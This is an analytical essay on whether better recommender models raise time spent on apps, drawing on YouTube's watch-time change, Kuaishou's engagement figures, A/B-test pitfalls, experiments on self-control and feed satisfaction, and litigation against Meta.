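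More supply doesn't guarantee more use, however. AI has made short plays, serial dramas with episodes of a few minutes, much cheaper to produce. Kuaishou (2026) reported that the supply of short plays on its platform grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. In the third quarter, daily time per user was lower than a year earlier. The comparison is weak because much else changed, and time might have fallen further without the plays. But five times as many plays doesn't necessarily mean five times as many that a viewer would enjoy, particularly if many are similar.

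### Friends and creators

People use a social app more when others respond to them. Dean Eckles, René Kizilcec and Eytan Bakshy tested this on Facebook in *Estimating Peer Effects in Networks with Peer Encouragement Designs* (2016). The effect is hard to measure from ordinary data because popular people may both receive more comments and enjoy Facebook more. The researchers therefore randomly encouraged some users' friends to give feedback on posts, so chance partly determined how much feedback each user received. People who received more feedback then gave more to others and kept posting.

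An app can strengthen these ties without changing its recommender. Kuaishou has added features to its private messages, and Kuaishou (2025) reported that the daily share of users messaging people they mutually follow had risen by more than three percentage points in a year. The company lists messaging alongside its recommender, user-acquisition campaigns and concerts, but doesn't say how much time each added.

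A recommender also affects the network. If it shows a beginner's video to people who like it, she gets comments and posts again, which gives other users more to watch. The 2023 experiment on X found that the recommender had a lasting effect on which accounts people chose to follow.

### YouTube's change of target in 2012

YouTube's switch from ranking by clicks to ranking by expected watch time is the best-known case of a company changing what its recommender optimizes for. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who led YouTube's recommendations, wrote in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, that views immediately dropped by 20%. YouTube kept the change because it believed watch time was a better sign of value to viewers than a click.

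YouTube judged its recommender by hours watched, although by views it had suddenly become much worse. Late in 2012 the company set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and it reached that goal in October 2016. According to Goodrow's account in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), this was roughly ten times the starting level, or growth of about 78% a year for four years.

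Nobody can say how much of the tenfold growth came from the new target, because over the same four years smartphones spread, creators uploaded far more videos, and YouTube replaced matrix factorization with deep networks. The 20% drop in views is much stronger evidence of the target's effect, because it came as soon as YouTube made the change, too quickly for phones or uploads to explain. So a new target can change a measure of engagement more than almost any published model upgrade has.

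The effect of a better model also depends on its training target. A more accurate model trained on clicks would have found misleading thumbnails more reliably, while the same model trained on watch time would have learned to avoid thumbnails that people click and regret within seconds. Kuaishou also found that results depended on the target when it changed the one used to train OneRec, its generative recommender.

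### Why the lifts from A/B tests can't simply be added

Compounding the lifts from every model upgrade and comparing the total with the growth in use gives an unreliable estimate of the model's share of that growth, even if every test was run honestly.

Adding up the gains from separate launches can overstate their combined effect, because the launches may keep some of the same people. Suppose 1,000 people open an app, and some of them would usually leave after a dull first video. One team improves the model that gathers candidates, another improves the model that orders them, and both run their tests in the same month against the same old system. Each change keeps ten people who would have left, but six people are in both groups. The two measured gains add up to 20 people, while the two launches together keep only 14. If the second team ran its test after the first change had launched, it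 would measure a gain of only four people, and the two results would add up to the correct total.

Tests can also end before users have adjusted. Goodrow describes YouTube's decision to stop recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before. Novelty causes the opposite error, making a change look better in a short test than it does later.

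Companies launch the changes that did well in tests, and some of those did well by luck. In the earlier example of teams testing changes that each truly add 0.5%, about 16 teams in 100 would get a statistically significant lift. If the company launched those 16 changes and added up the results, it would claim a gain of about 20%, when the true gain was 8%. *Winner's Curse* (2018), by Airbnb data scientists Minyong Lee and Milan Shen, describes this problem and proposes subtracting the expected amount of luck from the total. The error is much smaller at the largest platforms.

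The groups in a test also affect each other, because they share creators and friends. Let d be the direct effect of a new model on the people who have it, and suppose that every 1% rise in average use across the whole app leads creators and friends to post more, which raises everyone's use by a further s%. In a test on a small or large share of users, the treated group gains

d + s × (average rise across the app)

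and the control group gains the second term alone. The difference between the groups is d, whatever the share of users in the test. But when everyone has the new model, the total rise L must satisfy L = d + sL, so

L = d / (1 − s)

With d = 1% and s = 0.2, the test measures 1% and the launch adds 1.25%. The spillover can also be negative. If a better feed draws viewers to the same few live streamers, who then have less time to answer each viewer, s might be −0.2 and the launch would add only 0.83%. The value of s is usually unknown and could differ from one change to the next.

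A holdback fixes some of these problems. It measures the launches together, so overlap between them doesn't inflate the result, and a long holdback gives users time to adjust. It also removes most of the bias from launching changes that tested well by luck, because the company measures the effect again instead of reusing the results that led it to launch.

Held-back users watch the same creators and have the same friends as everyone else, so a holdback still measures d rather than L. Countries or cities with little contact between them would make better groups for measuring L, if all users in a place got the same system and there were enough places to average out local differences. Holdbacks also count maintenance as progress, as Netflix's probably did.

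### Kuaishou's daily time per user

Kuaishou has published the engagement gains from its new recommenders and, until recently, the average time each daily user spent on its apps. OneRec raised time spent on the main Kuaishou app by 0.54%, and OneRec-V2 raised it by a further 0.467%. These gains compound to 1.01%, or about 80 seconds a day for someone who spends 132 minutes there.

The table shows the company's third-quarter figures for each year because use varies by season. I calculated the yearly changes in time per user and the 2022 change in total time from the company's averages.

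| Third quarter | Minutes a day per daily user | Change in a year | Daily users | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 119.1 | — | 320.4 million | — |
| 2022 | 129.3 | +8.6% | 363.4 million | +23% |
| 2023 | 129.9 | +0.5% | 386.6 million | +6.9% |
| 2024 | 132.2 | +1.8% | About 408 million | +7.3% |
| 2025 | 134.1 | +1.4% | 416.2 million | +3.6% |
| 2026 | No figure | Fell | 417 million | — |

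Most of the growth since 2021 came before OneRec existed. Kuaishou reported that time per user rose by 15 minutes between 2021 and 2025, with 10 of those minutes gained in the first year. Growth had been even faster before that. Kuaishou reported full-year averages of 74.6 minutes in 2019 and 87.3 in 2020, and its *Annual Report 2022* gives 111.5 for 2021 and 129.2 for 2022. Kuaishou's recommenders improved in those years, but so did its supply of videos and live streams, and the pandemic kept many people in China at home for long periods.

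Only the first version of OneRec could have contributed much by the third quarter of 2025, because OneRec-V2 launched in the fourth quarter, according to the company's filings. If the first version's 0.54% increase had applied to all use, it would have added about 0.7 of the 1.9 minutes gained that year. OneRec could therefore explain over a third of the recent growth in time per user, but only a small part of the growth since 2021.

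The average then rose only 0.3% when OneRec-V2 arrived. Users spent 126.0 minutes a day in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with 125.6 a year earlier according to notes on the earnings call by Dolphin Research, an investment research firm. If both OneRec lifts had carried over in full, users would have spent only about 124.7 minutes without them, 0.7% less than the year before. So the lifts may have been real, with most of their effect offsetting a decline that had other causes.

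Seasonal changes are also much larger than any of these effects. Time per user fell by 6% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, about six times the size of the combined OneRec lift. Anyone who compared the quarter before OneRec-V2 launched with the launch quarter would have concluded that the new model reduced time per user.

The 1% estimate is uncertain. It applies to Kuaishou's main app, but the company's filings combine that app with Kuaishou Lite, where the two lifts compound to 2.0%. The combined average would therefore be between 1% and 2% if OneRec handled every request. But it handled only about a quarter of requests when Kuaishou described it in mid-2025. If the other three quarters gained nothing, the main app's gain would be about 0.25%.

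Kuaishou also improved models other than OneRec. Its researchers have reported lifts in app time of 0.096% and 0.083% from the retrieval and viewer–creator systems, 0.351% from a reranker, and 0.37% from the multi-decoder successor to OneRec. Compounding all six lifts gives about 1.9%. This total leaves out every upgrade that Kuaishou didn't write about and includes some that probably launched in 2026.

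Kuaishou doesn't separate the causes when it explains its growth. In 2023, it credited the growth in its users and traffic to its strategy for attracting users, its content and "continuous algorithm optimization" together. Its chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, gave a similar list on the call for the third quarter of 2024, according to a transcript published by Futu. Kuaishou estimated that large AI models, especially OneRec, had added 4% to 5% to domestic advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but it gave no such estimate for time spent.

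### What happened in 2026

Kuaishou became vaguer about time per user as the trend worsened. Its 2022 reports listed the figure in the table of operating metrics. The results for 2023 dropped it from that table, and the company then gave it in the text. In the first quarter of 2026, Kuaishou (2026) said only that it had "remained relatively stable". The release for the second quarter didn't mention time per user.

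In November 2026 Cheng told investors that time per daily user had declined from a year earlier and blamed competition in marketing, according to ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), a repost of the call's transcript. He gave no number. Kuaishou also said that expanding its use of GoalRank, a new generative reranker, had increased time spent on short videos without using more computing power, according to Yicai's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026).

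People with GoalRank can spend more time on the app than a control group even if both groups use it less than they did a year before. Some of the extra short-video time may also have replaced time spent on live streams, since Kuaishou's revenue from live streaming was falling throughout 2026.

A change in who uses the app could also lower the average time per daily user. Kuaishou's monthly users rose by about 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from 731 million to 819 million, while its daily users hardly changed. The share of monthly users who opened the app on an average day fell from 57% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, so Kuaishou had evidently gained many occasional users. If they spend less time in the app than other users on the days they open it, they lower the average even if nobody else's habits have changed.

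New users can change average time spent by as much as a new model does. From 2024 to 2025, Kuaishou gained about 8.7 million daily users, and average time spent rose 1.4%. If the new users spent 60 minutes a day on the app and the number of existing users stayed the same, existing users would have averaged 135.7 minutes, 2.6% more than the year before. If the new users were heavier users than average, existing users' gain would have been smaller than 1.4%. Kuaishou doesn't publish time spent by how long people have used the app, so outsiders can't correct for this effect.

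The yearly average also depends on Kuaishou's rivals, which improve their own recommenders and compete for the same users' time. Both groups in an A/B test can open the same rival apps, so the test measures how much time Kuaishou's new model adds given what competitors offer that month. Kuaishou could add 1% with each new model and still see its average fall if rival apps improved faster.

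## Is there a ceiling on the time a better model can win?

If rival apps were improving as well, Kuaishou's recommenders could keep doing well in A/B tests while the average time its users spent on the app fell. An app takes some of the time it gains from competitors, so it can win a larger share of people's attention without raising the total time they spend on all apps.

### Two apps that both pass their tests

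Suppose a woman spends 120 minutes a day on two video apps, A and B, and divides the time according to how attractive each one is to her:

time on A = 120 × a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the attractiveness of apps A and B. Both start at 1, so she spends 60 minutes on each app. A's engineers build a recommender that raises a by 2% and test it on a small random group. People like her in that group spend 120 × 1.02/2.02 = 60.6 minutes on A, a lift of 1%. B's engineers make the same improvement in the same month and also measure a 1% lift. After both companies launch their new recommenders, a and b are both 1.02, and she still spends 60 minutes on each app.

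If this happens ten times, each company can truthfully report lifts that compound to about 10%, even though nobody spends an extra minute on either app. A holdback wouldn't reveal the lack of growth. A user whom A had kept on its original recommender would now spend only 54 minutes there because B has improved, so A would measure an 11% gain. That gain is real in the sense that A needed all ten upgrades to keep its 60 minutes.

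The example assumes that the two apps share a fixed 120 minutes, but people can also take time from television, games or sleep. Suppose she has 300 free minutes a day and everything else has an attractiveness of 3, so she still starts with 60 minutes on each app. A 2% improvement in A now adds 0.96 minutes, of which 0.24 come from B and 0.72 from everything else. If both apps improve by 2%, each company measures a lift of 1.6% in its own test, and total time on the two apps rises by 1.2%. The effect of a better model on total time therefore depends on where its extra minutes come from.

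### Where the time goes when people leave an app

Researchers can study this by making an app costlier to use, or unavailable, and recording what people do instead. One large experiment of this kind came out of the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case accusing Meta of a monopoly in social networking. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, recruited 6,268 Americans who regularly used Facebook or Instagram on Android and installed software that recorded their time in every app. For four weeks in June 2023, the researchers paid half of them $4 for each hour they cut from one of the two apps.

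| | Paid to cut Facebook | Paid to cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time cut per day | 56 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Share that went to the other Meta app | 5% | 13% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 2% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Web browser | 10% | 18% |
| Other apps | 18% | 5% |
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |

The four rival social and video apps took about 19% of the time that people cut from Facebook and 45% of the time they cut from Instagram. If the same share applies when people add time, an extra hour on Instagram would take about 27 minutes from the other four. That may not hold exactly, because the payments cut use by more than half, and the few extra minutes a better model adds may come from somewhere else. But the pattern fits the 2020 election experiment, in which people with a chronological Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

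"Off the phone" includes television and computers, so it doesn't mean away from screens. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals for the share of time leaving the phone of about 21% to 58% for Facebook and zero to 59% for Instagram.

Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which Meta wanted to show that it competed with many other uses of people's time. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta and called the experiment the "single best evidence" of what people consider alternatives to its apps.

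Another experiment found that far more time moved off the phone. In *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) blocked Instagram or YouTube for one or two weeks on the phones of about 250 people, mostly from university participant pools, and compared them with about 120 others. He estimates that 82% of the Instagram time and 93% of the YouTube time moved off the phone. The interval for Instagram is 26% to 94%, which includes the 29% that Goodman and colleagues found.

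Some of the time probably moved to computers. In data from a browser extension, people without YouTube on their phones watched nine more minutes of it a day on a computer, about a fifth of the 49 minutes they had usually spent on it on the phone. Aridor calls the shift to computers minimal, but he estimates that the group's total computer use rose by 18 minutes a day, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 8 minutes to a rise of 44. His data therefore can't rule out that much of the lost YouTube time moved to computers.

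For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed an average of 60 minutes a day, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* People spent less time online overall, watched more television alone and saw more of their family and friends. So Facebook had been adding to their total time online, although some of the freed hour went to television.

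These experiments lasted a few weeks at most, but India's 2020 ban on TikTok shows what happens over a longer period. Meta's expert John List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose earlier use had followed the same path. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while the comparison countries showed no change. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and about 25% in the comparison countries. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measurement, and Facebook 10% or 12% more. Rival apps therefore gain a lot of time when a competitor disappears, but we can't calculate how much the total fell without knowing what share of the old TikTok time they captured.

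### Total time on social media

The most cited evidence that total time has stopped growing comes from the audience research company GWI, which analysed the online habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries for the Financial Times. The Irish Times' *Has social media finally peaked?* (2025) reports that time on social media peaked in 2022 and has declined since. People aged 16 and over in the developed world averaged two hours and 20 minutes a day at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on social media* (2025). That implies a peak of about two hours and 35 minutes. The Financial Times describes a smooth rise and fall over more than a decade, rather than a temporary increase during the pandemic.

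The fall was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users. Even so, 16- to 24-year-olds still spent more than two and a half hours a day, as FlowingData's *Passed peak social media maybe* (2025) points out. The trend also differed by region. Time fell faster in Asia-Pacific than in Europe, and it kept rising in North America, where it was 15% higher than in Europe, according to the7stars' *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked?*

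GWI relies on people's own estimates of their time, which are often wrong, but the level it reports looks plausible. The software that Goodman and colleagues installed recorded an average of 118 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and TikTok in their Facebook group and 143 minutes in their Instagram group. The participants already used Meta's apps regularly, so this is only a rough check, and it can't confirm the trend.

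The trend could be wrong if people have changed what they count as social media. Boasberg's opinion says that Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Someone who spends the evening watching strangers' videos may think of it as watching television and report less social media time than she did in 2018, even if she spends longer on the same app.

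Official time-use diaries, in which people record a whole day activity by activity, avoid some of these errors but aren't a good check on this trend. The American Time Use Survey records one main activity at a time and has no separate category for social media, so it misses much of the scrolling people do while watching television or riding a bus.

Other figures for the United States conflict. EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case* estimates that American adults will spend a steady 38 minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram together through 2027, and that TikTok's figure will fall from 19 minutes in 2023 to 18. Meta, which has the usage logs, reported double-digit growth in the time Americans spent on the two apps in the third quarter of 2025. GWI's finding that use is still rising in North America fits Meta's account better.

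A company's share of time is weak evidence about the total, because a company can lose share and still gain time every year. Two experts in the Meta case estimated Meta's share of time on a group of apps that included TikTok but not YouTube. One put it at 58% in 2022 and the other at 54% in 2025. If both are right and time on Meta's apps was flat, total time on the group grew by 7% (58/54). If time on Meta's apps grew by 10%, the total grew by 18%.

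The GWI figures stop at the end of 2024, before OneRec and the Reels launches that Meta credited in 2026. Since then Instagram has reported record time per user and Kuaishou has reported a decline, but neither report shows what happened to the total.

### What a flat total would mean

In these data, use doesn't level off at a high number of hours, as it would if people had run out of time. Two hours and 20 minutes is about 14% of a 17-hour waking day, and North Americans spend more than Europeans, so Europeans could evidently spend more too. A limit on free time also can't explain why use fell by nearly 10%.

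A softer limit is more plausible, because as an app takes up more of the day, each further minute displaces something the user values more, such as dinner with her family or sleep. Other forces may also have held the total down while recommenders improved. The apps compete with games and streaming services, which have improved as well. Governments can ban an app, as India did. Users may be trying harder to stay off the apps because they feel they get less from them. GWI found that the shares of people who use social platforms to keep in touch with friends, express themselves or meet others have each fallen by more than a quarter since 2014, while more people open the apps by reflex to fill spare time.

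Flat total time could mean that better models have stopped working, or that they still work but something else offsets their effect. Repeating the payment experiment every few years would help distinguish these explanations. If apps had become harder to put down, researchers would have to pay more than $4 an hour to get the same reduction, whether or not average time had changed. But the price would also rise if people enjoyed the apps more.

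Time is also bounded, so as use grows it responds less and less to how attractive a model makes an app. Suppose a person divides 300 free minutes in proportion to attractiveness, which is 1 for the app and 4 for everything else, so she spends 60 minutes on the app. If the app's attractiveness doubles five times, to 32, her time rises to 267 minutes, about four and a half times as much. A sixth doubling adds only 16 minutes, so anyone judging the app by her minutes would think its engineers had almost stopped making progress. This limit is separate from the ceilings that Netflix researchers fitted to their models' prediction scores, which are about how well a larger model can predict what people watch.

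The hours in a day also don't limit how strongly a system can influence a single decision. Deciding whether to believe a headline takes seconds, so a feed that got better at choosing persuasive false headlines might raise the chance that a reader believes one from 10% to 60% without keeping her on the app any longer. Meta has sometimes credited its advertising models with much larger gains in conversions than its recommenders achieved in time spent. Better matching of ads to buyers could explain all of the gains in conversions, so they aren't evidence that the ads exploited anyone. But they do show that a company's influence over what people choose can grow quickly while their time on the app grows slowly.

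## Do the gains come from better matching or from weak self-control?

In the tests that companies publish, better recommenders usually raise time spent by a percent or two at most. These gains could come from better matching, meaning the new model is better at finding videos people like, or from weak self-control, meaning it is better at finding videos people can't easily stop watching, even when they had meant to go to bed. Time spent rises either way, so researchers need other measures to distinguish the two.

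| Measure | If the gains come from better matching | If they come from weak self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the time spent | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Share of use that people regret | Stays flat or falls | Rises |
| Return visits | Rise | Rise through habit, or fall as people quit |
| Demand for limits on one's own use | Stays flat or falls | Rises |

Return visits are the hardest measure to interpret. People return to an app because they enjoy it or out of habit, and those who have spent too many evenings on it may delete it.

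The same upgrade can increase engagement through both better matching and weak self-control. A video feed that has become harder to stop watching may please a commuter with 20 minutes to fill and annoy a student with an exam in the morning.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled the distinction mathematically. Their opening example is a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may wish the host would move it. A host who goes only by how much people eat will refill it either way.

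In the model, a user watches videos or other items one after another, and two selves control what she does. Each video has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self. If it does, she watches the next one without deciding to. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to continue.

Each video is worth v to the reflective self while she is still interested. After each one she stays interested with probability q, and once her interest ends, further videos are worth nothing to her. Every video also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. The expected length of a session is

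videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is the number of videos she wants to watch. The second is the number she watches after she would have liked to stop. Her expected gain from the session is

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees what the impulsive self will do, so she opens the app only if the net benefit is positive.

Suppose W is 1. The table compares an original feed with three replacements that all lengthen her session from six videos to nine.

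| Feed | Videos she wants | Value of each (v) | Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Videos she watches | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Better matched | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 9 | 15 |
| Harder to stop | 5 | 3 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Padded | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |

An A/B test would show 50% more engagement for all three new feeds. Compared with the original, the better matched feed leaves her two thirds better off, and the one that is harder to stop leaves her a third worse off. The padded feed also leaves her worse off, although her self-control hasn't changed, like a series of eight instructional videos that covers what five good ones would have taught her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it is either harder to stop watching or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per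 item.

Lifts of the size companies usually report are ambiguous in the same way. Lengthening the session by 1%, from 6 videos to 6.06, raises her net benefit by 1.3% if she wants the extra viewing and lowers it by 0.7% if she doesn't.

The model also explains why some heavy users quit abruptly. If the company keeps making the original feed harder to stop, p eventually reaches about 0.91, and she watches 15 videos per session but gains nothing. Engagement rises in every test up to that point. With any further increase, opening the app would leave her worse off, so she stops using it and her viewing drops from 15 videos to none.

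This can happen even at a company that wants only to benefit its users, because the company observes how long they stay but not how much they benefit. It can also happen with good content. Suppose that videos that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 2p, and that she wants to watch five. As p rises from 0 to about 0.68, her net benefit grows from 5 to 9.7, because the extra enjoyment outweighs the unwanted viewing. Her net benefit then shrinks, reaching zero when p is about 0.93. Her sessions lengthen from 5 videos to 7 when her net benefit peaks, and to 19 when it reaches zero. A company could therefore improve people's lives with several generations of recommender and make them worse with the next, while engagement rose throughout.

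The model can't show which part of that curve a real app is on, because that depends on how much of their use people would rather avoid.

### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure self-control problems, which they define as using an app more today than you would have chosen in advance. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that gave no hint of the topic. Participants installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They averaged a total of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

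The researchers gave a random 60% of participants the ability to set a daily time limit on any app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people who reached a limit could not raise it for that day. Some people could get more time after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others had no way to get more. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched the use they said they wanted, but this was optional and unpaid.

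In the last weeks of the study, 78% of participants with access to the limits still had them set strictly enough to restrict their usual use. The limits reduced time on the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. This is hard to explain if people use these apps only as much as they want to.

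The study's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, depends on both the limits and a second experiment, in which a randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes less a day for three weeks, and 12 minutes less a day for the three weeks after that.

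Allcott and colleagues used the payments to measure habit. In their model, x is daily use in one three-week period and s is the stock of habit that a person brings into it. The stock changes according to

next s = ρ × (s + x)

where ρ is the fraction that survives from one period to the next. Each unit of s raises use by λ. The cut of 56 minutes therefore leads to a cut of λρ × 56 in the next period, which was 19 minutes, so λρ is 0.34. The speed at which the effect faded gives ρ:

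ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.3

These two numbers give a λ of about 1.15. If a person's daily use stays constant for a long time, her stock of habit settles at ρ/(1 − ρ) times that use. The habit then adds λ times this stock, or 0.49 minutes for every minute she spends.

In the first three weeks the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes. The researchers take this as the direct effect of temptation and let the habit effect build up:

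24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of 153 minutes. The payments can also be used to put a dollar value on the temptation. A charge of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, so a charge of about $1.09 an hour would cut it by 24.3 minutes.

The 16% was measured, but the 31% is a projection, and some evidence counts against it. If habits fade when people use an app less, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep to their limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. But 31% could also be too low, because most of their alternative calculations gave higher figures and the main estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which they probably didn't.

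Participants also vary widely around the average. The researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for about a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, 42% said they used their phone the right amount.

The loss is also small in money terms. Allcott and colleagues value it at about 22 cents a day per user, because people hardly value the time they would cut. Across 240 million American users, that is $19 billion a year. The estimate leaves out any long-term effects of heavy use, which the experiment couldn't measure.

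The participants were volunteers, and the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of them said they were using their phones more. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, puts the share at about one third, but it still relies on the 2020 experiment. The estimate therefore doesn't cover apps with the recommenders of 2025 and 2026, or TikTok, which the experiment didn't include.

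The study also doesn't separate the recommender from everything else that makes an app tempting. The limits participants set would have cut their earlier use of Facebook by 20 minutes a day, the most of any app, followed by web browsers at 10 minutes, YouTube at 8 and Instagram at 6. People can open a ranked feed in a browser, but they also use browsers for news, shopping and much else. So some of the phone use people want to limit probably has little to do with ranking.

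### Using an app and wishing it didn't exist

People can also use an app unwillingly without any lapse of self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students made choices with real payments. The usual measure of a product's value is how much a person would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, both apps made the students better off. But the value became negative when the measure also included the harm that the apps do to people who don't use them.

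A hypothetical student would need to be paid $40 to leave Instagram for a month by herself, because she would miss her friends' plans and jokes. But she would pay $20 for all of them, herself included, to leave together. The usual method counts the $40 as a benefit of Instagram, although she would prefer a world without the app. Most of the $40 compensates her for being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

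The student could decide calmly, a month in advance, to keep using the app, and she would be right to, given what her friends do. Time limits wouldn't help her much, and she would return to the app every day. An app can therefore have high retention, and its users can ask a high price to quit, even if they are unhappy and have perfect self-control.

This makes the table of predictions at the start less clear-cut. A better recommender can create the trap without exploiting anybody's judgment, by attracting more of a person's friends and so making it harder to stay away. The 2023 experiment on X and the Facebook experiments of 2020 couldn't measure this effect, because they changed the feeds of individual users while their friends stayed where they were. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) discusses the consequences for policy. For the question of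 what better models do, the finding is mainly a reason not to treat continued use as proof of satisfaction.

### What people say about the posts a ranker picks

A more direct approach is to show people what the ranker chose for them and ask whether they wanted it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed before the person could see them, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then viewed all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

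People liked the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the median ranked tweet would fall at about the 52nd percentile of the chronological feed. People liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations, so the ranker's small overall advantage must come from its non-political tweets or from showing a different mix of political and non-political tweets.

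The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also a little happier. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and negative emotions to fall, because they assumed that a company that tests its feeds for retention would end up with a pleasant one. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed.

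These results fit a mixture of better matching and weak self-control. In Twitter's holdback, users with the ranked timeline saw about 61% more posts a day than users without it. That is a very large gain in use for a very small gain in how much people wanted each post. The two gains aren't measured on the same scale, and a person could reasonably read far more posts if each were only a little better. But if better matching were the whole explanation, people shouldn't have liked the political tweets less.

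The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she said she wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore produce a feed they approve of that reinforces their prejudices. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

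Participants came from an online work platform, were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and rated tweets one by one in a survey instead of scrolling past them. Stated preferences also don't always match what benefits people. Someone may say in a survey that she wants fewer celebrity tweets but still be happy reading them.

More recent work on X is consistent with the main finding. Researchers asked users about their values on the Schwartz scale, a standard psychological list of basic human values, and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. According to Stanford (2026), X was more likely to amplify posts into a user's For You feed if they conflicted with the user's values than if they matched them. The paper's title attributes this to "value tensions in engagement" (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).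 Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, says people look for content that fits their values but react to content that provokes or offends them.

A reply can be a sign of interest or of outrage, and in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If a company keeps such weights, a more accurate model will find more posts that a user will argue with. The model correctly predicts her reaction, but the reaction doesn't mean she wanted the post. Whether a better model helps her depends on its target, as it did when YouTube changed its target from clicks to watch time.

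Reading a post that conflicts with one's values also isn't necessarily a failure of self-control. A reader may be glad to have seen an opposing view, and the X study compared posts with users' values without measuring whether users regretted reading them. Epstein's team has made a browser extension that reorders feeds by the user's stated values, though he warns that it could produce feeds that only echo the user's tastes.

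The Bluesky experiment mentioned earlier suggests that a less provocative feed needn't be less enjoyable. It tested an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a third feed that gave less prominence to people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive conversation. The team followed participants for two months and surveyed them every week. Northwestern reports that the third feed cut exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger engagement model would provoke people more than a weaker one.

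### The states' case against Meta

These questions reached federal court in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, when the trial opened in a suit that twenty-nine US states had filed against Meta in 2023. The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew of the risks and hid them, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denied this. On August 26, the two sides announced a proposed settlement of about $17 billion, payable over ten years. The deal ended the trial before the jury could reach a verdict and, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

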